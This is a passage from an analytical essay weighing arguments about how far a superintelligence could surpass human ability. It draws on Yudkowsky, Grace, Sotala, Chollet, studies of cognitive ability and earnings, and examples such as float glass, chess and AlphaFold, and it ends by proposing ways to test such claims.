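Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of someone in 1517 being shown the design of a modern air conditioner in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). They could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. An expert of the time estimating how cool a house could get in summer would have considered shade, thick walls and stored ice. Even with perfect reasoning about those methods, the estimate would have been far too pessimistic.

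Yudkowsky also points out that natural selection never produced animals with wheels or steel bones, because no series of small improvements leads to them. Engineers, who can plan several steps ahead, build cars and skyscrapers.

The air conditioner is evidence that unimagined options exist, but not that greater intelligence would find them. The engineers who built the first air conditioners around 1900 were presumably no smarter than people in 1517, but they knew more because scientists had spent the intervening centuries experimenting with gases. A superintelligence in 1517 would have needed some of those experiments too, though perhaps far fewer.

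In other cases people had thought of the better option but rejected or neglected it. Inventors patented ways of floating glass on molten metal half a century before Pilkington made one work, and Go teachers knew about the early corner invasion but told students to avoid it. A machine could have improved on those experts just by judging better which known ideas deserved more effort, without needing thoughts beyond human understanding. This makes large gains more plausible, since old practices have many abandoned ideas.

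### How narrow the human range is

Yudkowsky describes humanity as "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. He argues partly from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes to work together, and half the population had each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten (½¹⁰), which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities are therefore nearly universal within a species. Einstein's brain had the same basic parts as anyone else's, and it was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky concludes that we can learn little from the achievements of the cleverest people about what a mind with that much more size or speed could do.

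AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that the human range is wide. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The physicist William Shockley reported in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst. Chess programs took about forty years to improve from a rating of 1300, roughly a casual club player's, to world champion level. If the human range were tiny, programs should have crossed it quickly.

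These views conflict less than they seem to. AI Impacts compared the range of human ability with the range below it and left open how far ability could extend above it. Nearly identical designs can also perform very differently, since damage to one part can make a whole machine worse and every generation inherits new harmful mutations. A car with a flat tyre is much slower than the same model with four good ones, but the difference doesn't show how fast a better car could go. The evidence about AI is old and comes mostly from board games. More recently, language models caught up with superforecasters within a few years.

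Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), gives a more specific version of Alexander's argument about evolution. The size of the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, brains use a lot of energy, and nerve signals are slow. None of these limits depends on how useful more intelligence would be. Sotala adds that returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along but stayed large enough for evolution to keep favouring it.

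In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind researchers say they looked for a principled argument that AI would stop improving at the level of the best humans and found none, though they admit one may exist. They also note that many superhuman systems work very differently from people, which makes human limits a poor guide to AI's limits.

All these arguments concern how intelligent a system could become, not how much a particular task would benefit from more intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept them all and still think that nobody can forecast elections much better than trained people do.

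### Chimpanzees and the Stone Age genius

In his best-known comparison, Yudkowsky points out that even the smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but this doesn't show that humans can't walk on the Moon. He asks critics to explain why their arguments against superhuman machines wouldn't equally show that humans can't achieve much more than chimpanzees. Sotala cites Yudkowsky's observation that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, which suggests that a fairly modest biological change had enormous effects.

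Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains the difference. Her Stone Age genius had the same kind of brain as people today but almost none of their accumulated knowledge. She writes that human-level intelligence without culture gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". Human history supports her view. People with roughly modern anatomy have existed for about 300,000 years, and for more than 95% of that time nobody farmed.

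Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate knowledge but have accumulated very little, so something about human minds must make accumulation possible. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that the crucial human advantage was learning from others. This evidence is limited because adult humans reason about objects far better than toddlers do.

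If that is right, the chimpanzee comparison shows that a modest change in the brain can have huge effects when it lets a species start accumulating knowledge. AI systems could not repeat that step, because they inherit human knowledge from the start. They might accumulate new knowledge much faster than people, and Grace guesses that they would coordinate better with one another. That could be a very large advantage, but we can't infer its size from the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

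Comparing humans and chimpanzees at a single craft supports both sides. Some West African chimpanzees crack nuts with stone hammers, a skill that takes their young several years to learn. A skilled adult opens most nuts in a few blows, and a person using the same stone would hardly do better, so the method has little room for improvement. But people get far more nuts than chimpanzees do because they plant orchards and build shelling machines.

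### Speed, copies, memory and quality

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes several forms of superintelligence, which Sotala summarises. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than a person. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Only a quality superintelligence has to think better by definition. A larger memory could help any of them.

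How much speed helps depends on how much of the work is thinking. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast as now but have ordinary computers for their experiments. He guesses that progress might become 50 times as fast, which would mean only about 2% of research time now goes to things faster thinking can't shorten. In the cell-culture project described earlier, that share was two-thirds, so faster thinking helped far less. Extra time to think can partly make up for less intelligence, for example by letting a scientist plan each experiment more carefully, but it won't help with a problem the scientist could never solve.

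Copying could give AI an advantage even if no copy is more intelligent than the original. In Noahpinion, Smith points out that the number of human minds depends on birth rates, whereas a company can run more AI systems by building more data centres. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the past decade's trends continued for another ten years, the number of AI systems the world could run would grow by a factor larger than the human population. Copies could also share what each has learned. A school could train one excellent AI tutor and give every child a copy with all its experience. This would bring typical teaching up to the tutor's standard, but no copy would teach better than the original.

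When many minds work on one problem, the benefit depends on how well they combine. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a single game of chess, in which they chose each move by vote with advice from four strong players. Yudkowsky blames their loss on the slowness of human speech, which cannot join thousands of brains into one good player. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about human groups in general. The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech in any language conveys about 39 bits of information per second, while an ordinary network cable carries a billion. The comparison is rough, because a few spoken words can draw on much that the listener already knows, but AI systems could clearly share far more detail than people can.

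Identical copies also share blind spots, as copies of KataGo did, so a thousand copies of one expert may find fewer solutions than a thousand different experts.

Ord notes that recent economic models of AI development often treat progress as an increase in the amount of AI labour, which avoids measuring intelligence. These models may describe the effect of adding more copies of an AI well, but they don't show what greater intelligence would add.

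Memory is a less obvious advantage. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people can usually imagine how a situation will develop only if it involves no more than about three causes and six steps. In one of Klein's examples, a professor considered inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, and predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, and could not work through the consequences at all. Sotala suggests that a system able to handle many more factors might predict much better.

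One professor is weak evidence for this, and may just have known which factors mattered. In the Fragile Families Challenge, models that used thousands of variables did hardly better than a model with four. More memory helps only if there are enough data to learn how the extra factors interact. Sotala also warns that human working memory is not like a computer's memory chips, which an engineer can simply add. It may depend on skill at telling relevant information from irrelevant, in which case using a large memory well already requires better thinking.

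The quality of thinking matters when neither more time nor more helpers would be enough. Sotala divides expertise into recognising patterns and working out what will follow from them, and thinks AI could exceed people in both. How predictable a field is depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a good theory, and a more intelligent system might likewise find useful patterns in fields that look random to us.

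Such a system would still need to find out whether its predictions were right. Sotala lists professions in which people develop real expertise, such as weather forecasting and chess, and others in which they often don't, such as parole decisions and intelligence analysis. In the second group, cases differ widely and people may never learn whether they judged correctly. This weakens the argument that long practice brings people close to the ceiling, because people in a centuries-old profession can still have learned little from its mistakes. The lack of feedback would also slow a superintelligence, although it might learn more from each result.

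Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to combine all these advantages and to consist of millions of copies. But they say it should outperform tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010, and do the same work in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They also considered defining it as a system whose performance would not improve with help from a large group of people. They rejected this definition partly because people could use AI to improve their own abilities, which might make the standard much higher.

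This standard weakens the argument about unimagined options, because a well-organised human group could find some of them too. Pilkington, for example, needed only seven years and far fewer than ten thousand experts to develop float glass. People could therefore make some of the possible improvements on current practice with enough effort, and only the rest would require superintelligence. Where such a group could already achieve the best possible result, no system could outperform it except in speed. Genewein and colleagues also list physical and mathematical limits on any intelligence, but say these limits rarely settle whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible.

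### What ability does for people

If intelligence had sharply diminishing returns, we might see them among people. In 2021 Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested whether greater cognitive ability stops helping beyond some point. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare test scores in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Higher scores went with better results on most measures, and the researchers found no level at which the benefit ended. Where ability mattered, the relationship was usually close to a straight line.

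The same pattern continues among unusually able people. Sotala reports results from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed more than 5,000 gifted children into adulthood:

| Group | Share who earned a patent |
|---|---|
| General population | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 19% |

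Some of the difference may come from better universities, encouragement or more interest in technical work. But if ability stopped mattering near the top, we would not expect the share to double within the top 1% and more than double again beyond it.

In a 2023 study, Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test taken for military service. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average levelled off at about one standard deviation above the population's, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

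Both results can hold because the two teams asked different questions. Brown and colleagues asked how well people with high ability do, while Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how much ability highly paid people have. For example, suppose half of all workers have average ability and a basic salary of €50,000, and the other half are more able and have a basic salary of €70,000. Luck then multiplies each worker's pay, with a 1/*k*² chance of multiplying it by at least *k*.

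| Pay above | Average workers who reach it | Able workers who reach it | Share of these earners who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 25% | 49% | 66% |
| €1,000,000 | 0.25% | 0.49% | 66% |

Millionaires are no more likely to have high ability than people who earn €100,000, even though high ability raises everyone's expected pay by 40%. The Swedish plateau may therefore exist because luck or family background dominates at the top, rather than because ability stops helping there.

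We can't learn about minds far outside the human range from either study. If test scores follow a bell curve, a sample of 48,558 people contains about 66 who are three standard deviations above average and only one or two who are four above. A straight line through those data might continue beyond that range or soon flatten. We can't assume the Swedish plateau extends to such minds either, because even the most able men in the sample had human brains and worked in the same economy.

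Pay is also a poor measure of what intelligence can produce. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and adds that modern geniuses live much like everyone else. She explains that each person adds almost nothing to the total stock of technology, so someone twice as clever gets a larger share of the same technology rather than technology twice as good. But the few people who do add something important, as Einstein did, rarely receive most of its value.

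### Tools and shared knowledge

Chollet thinks people can get most of a machine's advantages from external tools. In 2017 he wrote that human intelligence lies mainly in civilisation, including its books and computers, rather than in individual brains. If he is right, we should compare a superintelligence with a well-equipped human organisation, and the superintelligence's lead would be much smaller.

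Grace partly supports this view, because she expects a machine with built-in abilities to have an advantage over a person using tools, which take effort to use. Good tools can still make the advantage small. An AI system that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who had image-generating software. The effort matters most for small, frequent tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, where others wouldn't bother with a calculator, but anyone will use a calculator before taking on a mortgage. The advantage therefore grows with the number of times a person has to consult the tool. If each use takes 30 seconds, 100,000 uses take more than 800 hours.

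Smith disagrees with Chollet about science, and suggests in Noahpinion that the world may contain "cloud laws", regularities too complex and diffuse for any person to grasp or explain but not too chaotic for a machine to use. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language with little success, and then AI models learned to produce language without them. Smith wonders whether economies or plasmas (hot, electrically charged gases) follow similar laws. Even a large group of scientists could not discover such laws by working together, because each would have to understand some part and explain it to the rest.

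Language is a doubtful example, because machines only caught up with a skill that people already had but could not explain. Protein folding is a better one. Nobody can look at the sequence of a protein's building blocks and see the shape it will fold into. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the shapes in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, and nobody has reduced what it learned to a short set of rules.

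Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool that biologists now use. He and Smith would then agree about the results and disagree mainly about whether to credit the people or the machine. But Chollet's view holds only if people can use such tools as well as a machine could. AlphaFold gives biologists a protein's shape but not an understanding of the regularities behind it. If a discovery required combining thousands of these regularities in one line of thought, a machine that had learned them all might make it even if a team of biologists with the same software could not. Nobody knows how many important discoveries would require this.

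Human limits may also be useful. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher cited by Genewein and colleagues, thinks people form general ideas partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can absorb far more may not need such ideas and so may never learn to form them. If Lawrence is right, a system that relied on cloud laws might predict well in familiar conditions but fail in new ones, where a simple law would still apply. Researchers could test this by training a system on ordinary conditions and comparing its predictions in extreme conditions with those of the best simple theory.

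### Whether the argument can be tested

In its loosest form, the argument can support a claim that almost any task has room for improvement. Someone can always say that a much better method of teaching may exist and that we aren't clever enough to imagine it, and no number of failures to find the method would prove them wrong. One could just as easily say that every promising method may face an obstacle nobody has imagined. Without further evidence, we can't infer from either possibility how much room for improvement there is.

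But the argument doesn't support every claim of a larger advantage. The 2007 proof about checkers and OpenAI's November 2026 proof about matrix multiplication cover all possible methods, including those nobody has thought of. No superintelligence will beat a perfect checkers player or find a general way to multiply large matrices with an exponent below 9/4. At most, it could work around such a limit, for instance by designing software that needs fewer matrix multiplications. Crafts and teaching have no comparable proofs, so claims about them need other evidence.

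History could help show how often experienced people mistake a local optimum for a ceiling. A historian might collect a hundred practices that experts in 1900 described as nearly perfect, chosen without regard to what happened later, and count how many have since been replaced by something several times better or cheaper. The count would be a minimum, since people may not yet have found the best replacements. A list of famous successes such as float glass can't show how common such mistakes are, because it leaves out things that have hardly changed, such as forks.

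The argument would face a stronger test if its supporters named a task, a measure and the size of the gain they predicted before an AI system tried the task. The recent work on matrix multiplication comes close to such a test. It is good evidence that a machine can leave a local optimum where experts have settled, but it does not show that the machine had an idea beyond human reach, since a person wrote out an explicit version soon afterwards.

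A fair test in teaching would have to let the AI change more than its explanations. It might choose the timetable, the order of topics, the size of groups and what children do between lessons. Some of the best human teachers would get the same freedom and budget with similar pupils, and researchers could compare the children's reading and mathematics after several years. If AI far surpassed people in most other intellectual work but repeatedly failed to beat those teachers, it would be much harder to defend the claim that teaching can be greatly improved in ways no one has imagined.
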